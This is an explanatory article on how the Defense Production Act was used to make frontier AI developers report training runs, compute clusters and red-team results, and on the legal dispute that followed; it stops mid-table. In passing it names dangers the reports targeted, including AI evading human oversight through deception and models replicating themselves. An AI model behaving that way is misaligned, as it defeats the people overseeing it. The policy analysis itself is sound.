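# Defense Production Act Reporting of Frontier AI Training Runs and Its Confidentiality

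## The Defense Production Act and the government's power to question industry

The Defense Production Act, a US law passed in 1950, lets the President direct and question private industry for national defense. President Joe Biden put it to a new use on 30 October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on that work to the Department of Commerce. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed two reporting rules the same year. The Act's secrecy clause generally barred officials from disclosing what developers submitted. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

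### Training runs, and why a government might want notice of them

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, which are close to random before training. In a training run, computers feed the model examples, many of them text, measure the error in its output, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this for weeks or months. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

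An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total used in training measures a run's size. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform roughly 8.6 × 10^21 in a hundred days. Ten thousand such chips would perform 8.6 × 10^25 if they never sat idle, but in practice they spend much of the time waiting for data and for each other. To spread one run over that many chips, a developer needs a computing cluster, which is a group of machines joined by fast networking.

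The developer then has to find out what its model can do. Red-team testing means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or reveal dangerous abilities. Testers might try to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, or check whether it can help someone break into a computer network.

The argument for advance notice of large training runs is that it lets the government ask about security and testing before the finished model is released or stolen. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists, and by then a thief may be able to copy the weights, with no way of getting them back. The developer can report the rough size of a run much earlier, because chips, buildings and electricity take months to arrange.

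The size of a training run is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations, so over time a fixed reporting threshold misses more of the models that could be dangerous. The US government still treats large-scale computing as a security matter. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs industry surveys and export controls, says the aim is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on US chips.

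### A Korean War law with a widening purpose

Congress passed the Act on 8 September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, to speed up mobilization, as Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a report for Congress, traces the Act to the two War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, the second of which already let the President demand records and reports from industry. A government needs such information to know what factories can produce before it directs their production.

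The original Act had seven titles. Four of them let President Truman requisition property, cap wages and prices, force settlements in some labor disputes, and control consumer credit. Congress let those four lapse in 1953 and kept the other three.

Title I, the best-known part of the act, lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, and the company generally has to accept them. The Department of Defense does this routinely, putting a priority rating on virtually every eligible contract, according to Neenan and Nicastro. Civilian agencies do it in emergencies. In the testimony *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, congressional analyst Levin (2025) counts 515 priority-rated orders and contracts by the federal disaster agency after the 2017 hurricanes. In April 2020 the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000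 ventilators.

Title III authorizes loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to help companies add production capacity. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705, which gives the government the power to demand information.

All the major powers depend on the phrase "national defense". In 1950 it covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Levin follows the additions since then:

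- energy production, stockpiling and space, by 1992
- emergency preparedness, in 1994
- protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, in 2003
- homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, in 2009

Presidents have used this latitude. In 2026 Trump invoked the Act for munitions, a very traditional use (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). In October he formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Two weeks earlier, the Department of Energy had set out plans to spend up to $150 million in Title III money on petroleum refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

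Critics think this has gone too far. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of "an ever-expanding definition of national defense" that serves administrations of both parties. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, reads the Act as a tool for obtaining tangible goods in a crisis, and objects to Trump's 2020 order keeping meat plants open, Biden's 2022 use of the Act for infant formula, and the AI order. Congress is at least partly responsible for the expanding definition, because it wrote each addition into the statute. It also has to keep renewing most of the Act, and has done so more than 50 times.

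### What section 705 allows

The government's power to question industry is set out in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Subsection (a) authorizes the President to obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. A 2012 executive order delegated it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out.

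The government may question "any person". The Act's definition of a person includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and state and local governments, and BIS reads it to cover universities, charities and federal agencies too. The text does not limit the power to defense contractors, so an AI developer that has never sold anything to the military also counts as a "person".

The government may collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation is a standing rule that binds everyone who fits its description and can require reports on a schedule. A subpoena is a legal order to a particular recipient. "Otherwise" covers other methods, such as the questionnaires BIS normally sends.

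The text is stricter about purpose, or at least it used to be. Information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's judgment, to enforcing or administering the Act. On a strict reading, every question must serve some other job the Act gives the government, such as ranking contracts. Yet Commerce had been sending mandatory surveys for general studies of industries since the mid-1980s. In December 2003 Congress added a sentence stating that the power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can meet defense needs. BIS describes the amendment as clarifying an existing power, but it could equally suggest that the older text left room for doubt. Either way, surveys now have an explicit legal basis, provided they really are studies of what industry can do for defense.

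Subsection (a) also requires the President to write two conditions into regulations. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and the government must be sure that no adequate and authoritative data are available from any federal "or other responsible ...". BIS's own regulation weakens this limit on duplicate questions a little, by requiring only that the data not already be available to BIS. If another agency holds the same information and BIS cannot get it, BIS may ask the company again.

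Under subsection (b), a company can keep its original records where they are if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on what they contain. Under subsection (c), anyone who willfully refuses to comply with the section faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992.

### How a BIS survey works

For decades BIS ran its surveys under internal policies. It then put those policies into a regulation, 15 CFR part 702, which appeared in the Federal Register (2015) and took effect on 14 August 2015. The draft drew only two comments, one calling the Act outdated and the other mostly about insurance law, and BIS made no substantive change.

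A study usually starts with a request from another part of the government. BIS and the requesting agency then choose respondents by how likely they are to have relevant information. Distance from the finished product does not exempt a company. BIS gives the example of a raw-materials supplier that would receive a survey despite being several transactions removed from the item under study.

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, reviews the questions under the Paperwork Reduction Act before a survey goes out. The survey's cover carries the office's control number and an expiration date, as on the form for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* of the microelectronics industry. If a survey covered by the Paperwork Reduction Act lacks a valid number, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it.

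A letter to each respondent sets the deadline. The answer has to be complete, and a company that gives a total where the form wants specifics has not complied. Secrecy agreements with customers or suppliers are no excuse, because the statutory duty overrides them. BIS may excuse a recipient that

- has no physical presence in the United States
- has no connection with the subject of the survey
- closed more than 12 months before the survey arrived
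- has been in business for less than a year

BIS can also exempt someone where answering would be impractical or take unreasonably long. The exemption for businesses less than a year old is relevant to AI because a well-funded start-up can do a lot in its first twelve months, though BIS may refuse it. Extensions generally run to two weeks at most, and requesting one does not suspend the deadline.

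If a company refuses to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and a company that disobeys the order is in contempt. The government can also prosecute willful refusal separately as a crime. The $10,000 fine is trivial for a large company, but the threat of prison is serious for the people responsible. Section 705 sets no limit on the penalty a court may impose for contempt.

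### The 2024 survey of older chips

A survey of semiconductors shows how the government ordinarily uses this power. On 18 January 2024, eight days before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its questionnaire to AI developers, its *BIS Deploys Assessment On The Use Of Mature-node Chip* (2024) announced a study of older-generation chips, which are used in cars, medical devices and telephone networks. The Secretary of Commerce had requested the study because of concern about reliance on Chinese factories. BIS called it a one-time collection and said the bureau had conducted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Congress had ordered a separate, larger chip survey under section 705.

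According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mature Node Semiconductor Assessment*, companies the bureau had contacted were legally required to complete the form, an Excel file. Anyone else could volunteer comments until 30 April 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the results that December in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. It had data from 22 chip suppliers and from 97 companies (with nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue) that put chips into their products. Of the chip users, 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained chips from China-based foundries (contract chip factories). Another 38 percent knew some did, and 17 percent could say they provided products with none. BIS estimated that such chips made up 2.8 percent of the total by count and 1.3 percent by value.

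The government can force a company to answer a survey, but no penalty can fix that 44 percent, because many of these companies bought their chips through distributors or inside finished components and generally were not told which foundry made them. AI developers are better placed to answer because they know what they are training and on which machines.

The public report contains totals and anonymous remarks. Three large respondents accounted for over half of all the older chips the survey identified and 80 percent of those estimated to be Chinese, but the report does not name them. When it quotes a respondent, it replaces the company's name with a word in brackets.

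The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still surveys industry under section 705. It reprints part 702 in full on its survey pages and tells respondents that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. On 16 November 2026, it began sending notices for one such survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

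## What the October 2023 executive order required AI developers to report

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require companies to report. The order itself put no reporting duty directly on any company. It cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, without singling out section 705, and gave the aim as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This wording is about supply and could apply equally well to steel or ammunition. Subsections (c) and (d), on foreign customers of US cloud companies, rested on a different law.

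### Reports on models

The order required companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". It used the term "dual-use foundation model" for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

Developers had to describe any training or development under way or planned. This included the physical and cyber defenses around the training process, since an intruder who tampers with the data or code can change how the finished model behaves. Reporting planned work was the demanding part, because companies normally guard their next model closely and now had to tell a government department about it before it existed.

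They also had to describe how they protected the model weights and state who owned them and who possessed them. The owner and possessor may differ if, say, a developer stores its model on a cloud company's machines.

Then came red-team testing: the results, and whatever the company had done to make the model safer. The tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's standards agency, but the agency had until late July 2024 to write it. In the meantime companies had to report any tests they had already run on

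- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

The order did not require developers to run these tests or adopt any particular security measure, as Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They think the reporting duty still strongly encouraged both, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. That is plausible, though the pressure is weaker when the public never sees the answers. Section 4.2(a) also did not let Commerce delay or forbid a training run, whatever the reports contained.

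### Reports on computing clusters

The order separately required companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. An investment fund or university that had never trained a large model could therefore have had to report its machines, while a developer that rented all its computing power might have had to report only its models.

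### The definition and the interim thresholds

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its construction and partly by its abilities. A model had to meet all of these conditions:

- it learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without people labeling the answers)
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters (weights)
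- it was applicable across a wide range of contexts
- it performed at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger security, the security of the national economy, or public health or safety nationally, or someone could easily modify it to do so

The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against these uses, which makes sense because someone who steals the weights can often remove the safeguards.

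Nobody can check whether a model that is still only planned meets the performance condition. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, what developers had to report depended on the amount of computing power involved.

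| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with the machines in one data center and networking of over 100 gigabits per second between them |

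These thresholds did not depend on whether a model was dangerous. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations was covered even if it was very poor at chemistry and hacking, while a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25 was not. The biology threshold fits the definition especially badly, because a model trained almost entirely on DNA has not learned from "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Since the interim rule applied to "any model" over the threshold, the threshold seems to have overridden the definition.

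The threshold was written in the past tense, covering a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the reporting duty extended to planned runs. Presumably a company had to report a run that would exceed the threshold once finished, though the order did not say so explicitly.

### The size of a 10^26 run

A common rule of thumb for the length of a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

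where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

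Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure, which is less than two-fifths of the threshold. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. This assumes a low rental price for chips and excludes staff and earlier experiments. The cost grows in proportion to the number of operations, so under the same assumptions a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000. Many university laboratories could afford that, so the biology threshold applied to a very different kind of organization.

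Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biology threshold made sense at all. Researchers had not firmly established how specialized biological tools improve with more computing, and data quality seemed to matter much more for these tools than for general models. As of July 2024, one biological model was estimated to have used more than 10^23 operations in training.

The order also did not specify which stages of training count toward the threshold. Developers usually begin with pre-training, the long first run on a large amount of data, and then train the model further to make it useful. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, since the later stages usually added only about 1 percent more computation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, has since grown in importance, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their advice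 is now dated, because a model could finish pre-training below 10^26 operations and cross the threshold in the later stages. California's 2025 law, which uses the same figure, counts those stages too.

### The size of a 10^20 cluster

The two general thresholds fit together. A well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of a cluster's theoretical maximum. A cluster exactly at the threshold would then perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, and

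10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The order therefore required reports on any cluster that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster half the minimum size would need 58 days, which is still practical, so a developer might have to report a model even though no one had to report the cluster that trained it.

The number of chips needed for such a cluster depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but numbers coarser. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for training when Biden signed the order, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 1,979 trillion at 8-bit. Reaching 10^20 operations per second therefore takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit or about 51,000 at 8-bit. It takes about 320,000 of the older A100s, which have a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion.

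The order does not specify which precision to use. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers (the computer's usual way of storing fractions), and defined an integer operation similarly for whole numbers. Neither definition gives a number of bits. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the chip's fastest mode, but "for training AI" suggests the precision developers actually train with, which was mostly 16-bit in 2023, though 8-bit training was possible. The owner of 70,000 H100s had a capacity of about 0.7 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision and 1.4 × 10^20 at 8-bit, and could have argued in good faith that there was nothing to report. The threshold for models is mostly unaffected, because the rule of thumb gives the same number of operations at any precision.

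Machines could meet the networking condition through indirect links. The order required them to be "transitively connected", so if machine A links to B and B links to C, A and C belong to the same cluster. The location condition was stricter, because a cluster had to be in a single data center. An owner who split the chips between two data centers had two smaller clusters, and perhaps no report to make, even if a fast link let both clusters train one model together. BIS proposed a different definition in September 2024.

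AI data centers have since grown far beyond this threshold. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest known one, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, nearly seven times the threshold at 16-bit precision. If one job could use all of it at 40 percent efficiency, it would pass 10^26 operations in just over four days.

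### Which models crossed the line

No publicly known model crossed the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations in 2023 or 2024. Heim and Koessler noted that the order's thresholds were meant for future models, and that as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute used for some of the largest models.

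| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

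Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. But xAI almost certainly began the reportable training run while the order was in force, because even a cluster twice the size of the reporting threshold would need about 67 days to perform the run's 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

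Most of these figures are outside estimates, and some are very rough. When a developer discloses the number of parameters and tokens, or the chips and the training time, Epoch AI can calculate the total directly. Otherwise it often estimates the total from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, it gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which spans the reporting threshold. Its list from around mid-2025 had 33 models above 10^25, but it could give no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A mandatory report would have replaced these estimates with the developer's own number, at least for the officials allowed to read it.

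Counts of models trained with more than 10^26 operations are accordingly small for 2025, and a little inconsistent. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that two public models were above that threshold in April. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote in October that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The online commentary *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used perhaps 10 to 25 times as much computing as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations.

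Most of the published evidence for 2026 is projection. Grok 4 is still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, but leading developers don't disclose their totals, so many runs are left out. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to about 80. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore a few dozen, of which outsiders can identify only a handful with any confidence.

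### The case for counting operations

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can trigger reporting before training begins. Developers estimate the number of operations in a large run beforehand because they have to budget for it, whereas test results and user numbers come too late for advance notice. The figure is also easy to calculate and hard to game, because a company that cuts its training to stay under the threshold will, other things equal, end up with a worse model.

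Whether the figure has much to do with danger is more contentious. Heim and Koessler argue that more training operations predictably reduce a model's error (a pattern researchers call a scaling law), that lower error tends to bring greater ability, and that greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that the result is "a very crude proxy". They defend it as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Regulators use such filters elsewhere. The European Union, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their wider risks.

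The 2023 order's compute threshold was a crude filter, but that is easier to accept because exceeding it only triggered reporting. The developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had some extra paperwork. The threshold is harder to defend when it misses a dangerous model, because the government then gets no report.

### Models that the threshold misses

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and points to training methods that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. Their reply depends on regulators making those adjustments. Section 4.2(b) allowed Commerce to change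 the threshold, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

Singer and Phillips-Robins cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The models it had released by October 2025 fell below the 10^26 threshold, yet US government testing found them far easier to hijack or persuade to ignore their safeguards than similar American models. This is only moderately good evidence against the threshold, because weak safeguards are a different problem from dangerous ability, and a weak model with no safeguards may do little harm. But it does show that a developer can be well below the threshold and still have information a security official would want.

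A finished model can often do better if it uses more computing power to work longer on each question or make many attempts, but none of that counts towards the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might become as powerful as those above it this way. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can deliberate at length. The 2025 paper also cautions that a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times as much computing power, because the gains level off until researchers find better ways to use it. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but are not enough by themselves.

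Grok 4 illustrates the opposite problem with the threshold, that a larger training run may not produce a markedly more capable model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' more efficient methods. If so, the number of training operations better predicts how one company's models will compare with each other than which company has the most capable model.

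An alternative is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers AI whose results on a broad set of tests are no more than a year behind the best. This definition is closer to what regulators care about, and it would cover an efficient model that cost little to train. But it requires a model to test, so it could not have replaced the order's reporting trigger for planned training runs.

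### Keeping the number up to date

More efficient training is a reason to lower a fixed threshold over time, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets are a reason to raise it, because they push more and more models above it. If the threshold had stayed at 10^26 operations, a reporting system for a few companies would have grown to cover a whole industry. Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, and Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

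Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for that version stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The workload would be manageable, but setting the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, which companies rarely publish. Commerce could have worked it out from the confidential reports, but announcing the new threshold each year would have revealed roughly how much computing power the leading company had used.

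Any version of the threshold also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that the US and European rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check that a total is right or that a company has declared every run. Heim and Koessler say cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. The order did not require that check for domestic developers, but it did require reports on clusters as well as models, which would have given Commerce a rough check of its own. Commerce could have questioned a company that declared a cluster far above the threshold but no large training run.

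## The first mandatory survey in 2024 and the dispute over its legal basis

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI developers a survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in the 2023 order. It later wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it chose the recipients because they were developing, or planned to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in a September press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but answering was mandatory.

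A survey was probably the fastest way to meet the deadline. Before putting new questions to the public, a federal agency normally has to invite comments for 60 days and then for another 30, which would have used up all 90 days the order allowed. But BIS already had an umbrella approval from the Office of Management and Budget, number 0694-0119, for surveys of critical industries. BIS said it would use that approval for the quarterly reports it proposed in September. It did not explicitly say that the January survey used it too, though it is hard to see how else BIS could have sent an enforceable survey in time. The approval had room for a few AI developers, since *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS's 2025 request to extend it, allows for 28,000 respondents spending an average of 11 hours each.

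### What officials said the survey asked

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan in remarks at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. A law firm's summary, Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), lists the information to be reported as computing power, safety testing details, and ownership of the data going into the model. The order covered ownership of the model weights, not the training data, so either the survey went further than the order or the summary is mistaken on this point. Raimondo also said companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model. Taken literally, that would have included small experiments far below 10^26 operations, so she was probably speaking loosely.

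Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, instead emphasized product safety. He told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That goal has little to do with whether American industry can supply the military, as critics of the order would soon complain. Companies had by then agreed on categories of safety tests but had no common standard for them, so Commerce may have had trouble comparing results across companies.

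The fullest official statement about companies' answers came in October 2024, in a list of achievements for the order's first anniversary. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. The department named no company and gave no numbers.

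### What Commerce never made public

Commerce never published the questionnaire, the list of recipients, the number of replies or any summary of the findings. The public knows much more about the survey of older chips that BIS announced eight days earlier. No company appears to have acknowledged receiving the AI survey. BigDATAwire's *AI Companies Will Be Required to Report Safety Tests to U.S. Government* (2024) named Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI as companies expected to give the government data. A later client note, Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, refers only to "major AI developers and compute providers".

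Not naming the recipients is normal for these surveys. In a notice to respondents, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats even a company's participation as exempt from public records requests. Withholding the blank questionnaire is harder to justify, since it contained no company's secrets. A BIS survey normally has a glossary, according to the regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, and the definitions mattered here because the order didn't specify which numerical precision an owner should use to measure a cluster. Outsiders cannot tell whether BIS settled the question in January or left each company to choose.

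BIS gave one clue to the number of companies involved, a September 2024 estimate that "between zero and 15" exceeded the reporting thresholds. Starting the range at zero is strange, because BIS had been reading companies' answers for months. BIS also wrote that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing public estimates from Epoch AI. It may have been trying not to hint at what the confidential answers contained. The range doesn't give the number of survey recipients, because BIS also surveyed companies that were only planning such models.

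Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, told Congress he had heard that some companies received an earlier request in mid-December 2023, and that it sought "a lot of sensitive information". His account is secondhand and unconfirmed, and BIS dates its survey to 26 January 2024. An informal request or a draft could explain the difference.

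### The argument that the Act is about production

Opposition began before most companies could have answered the survey. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Politico that the Act's title made plain it was about production, not restriction. In February the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Raimondo with the same objection and a list of questions. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the dispute on 21 March 2024, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The subcommittee's Republican chair, Nancy Mace, called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal".

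Chilson gave the most developed version of the argument at the hearing. He said the Act deals with threats to the supply of things the country needs for defense, and AI was not in short supply. If anything, he argued, the White House seemed worried about having too much of it. He also said the reporting duty would not increase production and would only create sensitive paperwork for the government.

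This would be a serious objection to an order that used the Act to rank contracts or subsidize factories, but it is much weaker against a survey under section 705, whose sentence on industry studies does not require a shortage first. Such a requirement would make little sense, because officials often need a survey to find out whether there is a shortage. Since the 1980s, BIS surveys have produced only information.

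The witnesses seemed not to know this history. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information rather than encourage production. Thierer knew of no case, and Chilson could point only to the new AI request. A supporting document from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists nearly 100 surveys and assessments in 30 years, under a program that can compel answers. Chilson later made a narrower claim, that nobody had used the Act for a regulatory purpose such as making a product safer. This is a better argument because the older surveys mostly asked about topics such as suppliers, employment and finances.

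Representative Jay Obernolte raised the objection with Raimondo in June 2024, at a hearing on her department's budget. He said that Congress meant the Act for wartime, that the country was not in a declared war, and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied, "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles", and listed AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones as modern equivalents. This account comes from *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an opponent of the reporting duty.

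Neither argument was very convincing. Congress never declared war in Korea, so the Act cannot have required a declared war even in 1950, and the Pentagon uses it every day in peacetime. But Raimondo answered by listing important technologies, and a technology's importance does not give the Commerce Department power over it. A statute expressly allows industry studies, but she did not mention it, at least in the published extract.

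### Mehra's case against the order

Mehra, writing for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, makes the most careful case against the order. She accepts that section 705(a) is a plausible source for the reporting duty and that its wording gives the President "significant discretion". But she argues that the information must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, which is concerned with making goods and services available for national defense. She thinks the order's real purpose was to gather material for future regulation of AI.

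To show this, Mehra quotes the order's passages on ethical development, discrimination, the displacement of workers and labels for AI-generated content. They come from its opening statements of purpose and policy, which cover all of its programs. The reporting section itself concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the theft of model weights. These are much closer to national defense, so the quotations are weaker evidence than she suggests. Buchanan's remark about public release would have supported her point better.

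Mehra proposes a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision about an order that President Bill Clinton issued under a government purchasing law. The court looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. She says the test, applied to AI, would require a connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat, and measures that meet a tangible defense need.

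Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a President who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She thinks the Act would also allow an order making developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. Such an order would be more intrusive than the 2023 order, which did not require anyone to run a test or change a model. In her view, then, the government can use the Act to question AI companies, and even to direct them, if it gives a good enough defense reason.

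### The defense reasons BIS gave

In September 2024, BIS gave its reasons in the preamble to the quarterly rule, the explanation that precedes the legal text. It quoted the power in section 705(a) to obtain information and require reports, along with the sentence on industry studies. It added that the Act links the international competitiveness of US industry to national defense. BIS then argued that AI was becoming part of defense production. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were using AI models to make their products more accurate and maneuverable. Makers of satellites, cameras and radar used models to pick out signals from noise, and security companies used them to respond faster to cyberattacks.

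BIS wrote that dual-use foundation models could further improve all these products and that other countries were already trying to put the models to military use. It identified four resulting needs.

| Defense need | What BIS wanted to know | What the government could then decide |
|---|---|---|
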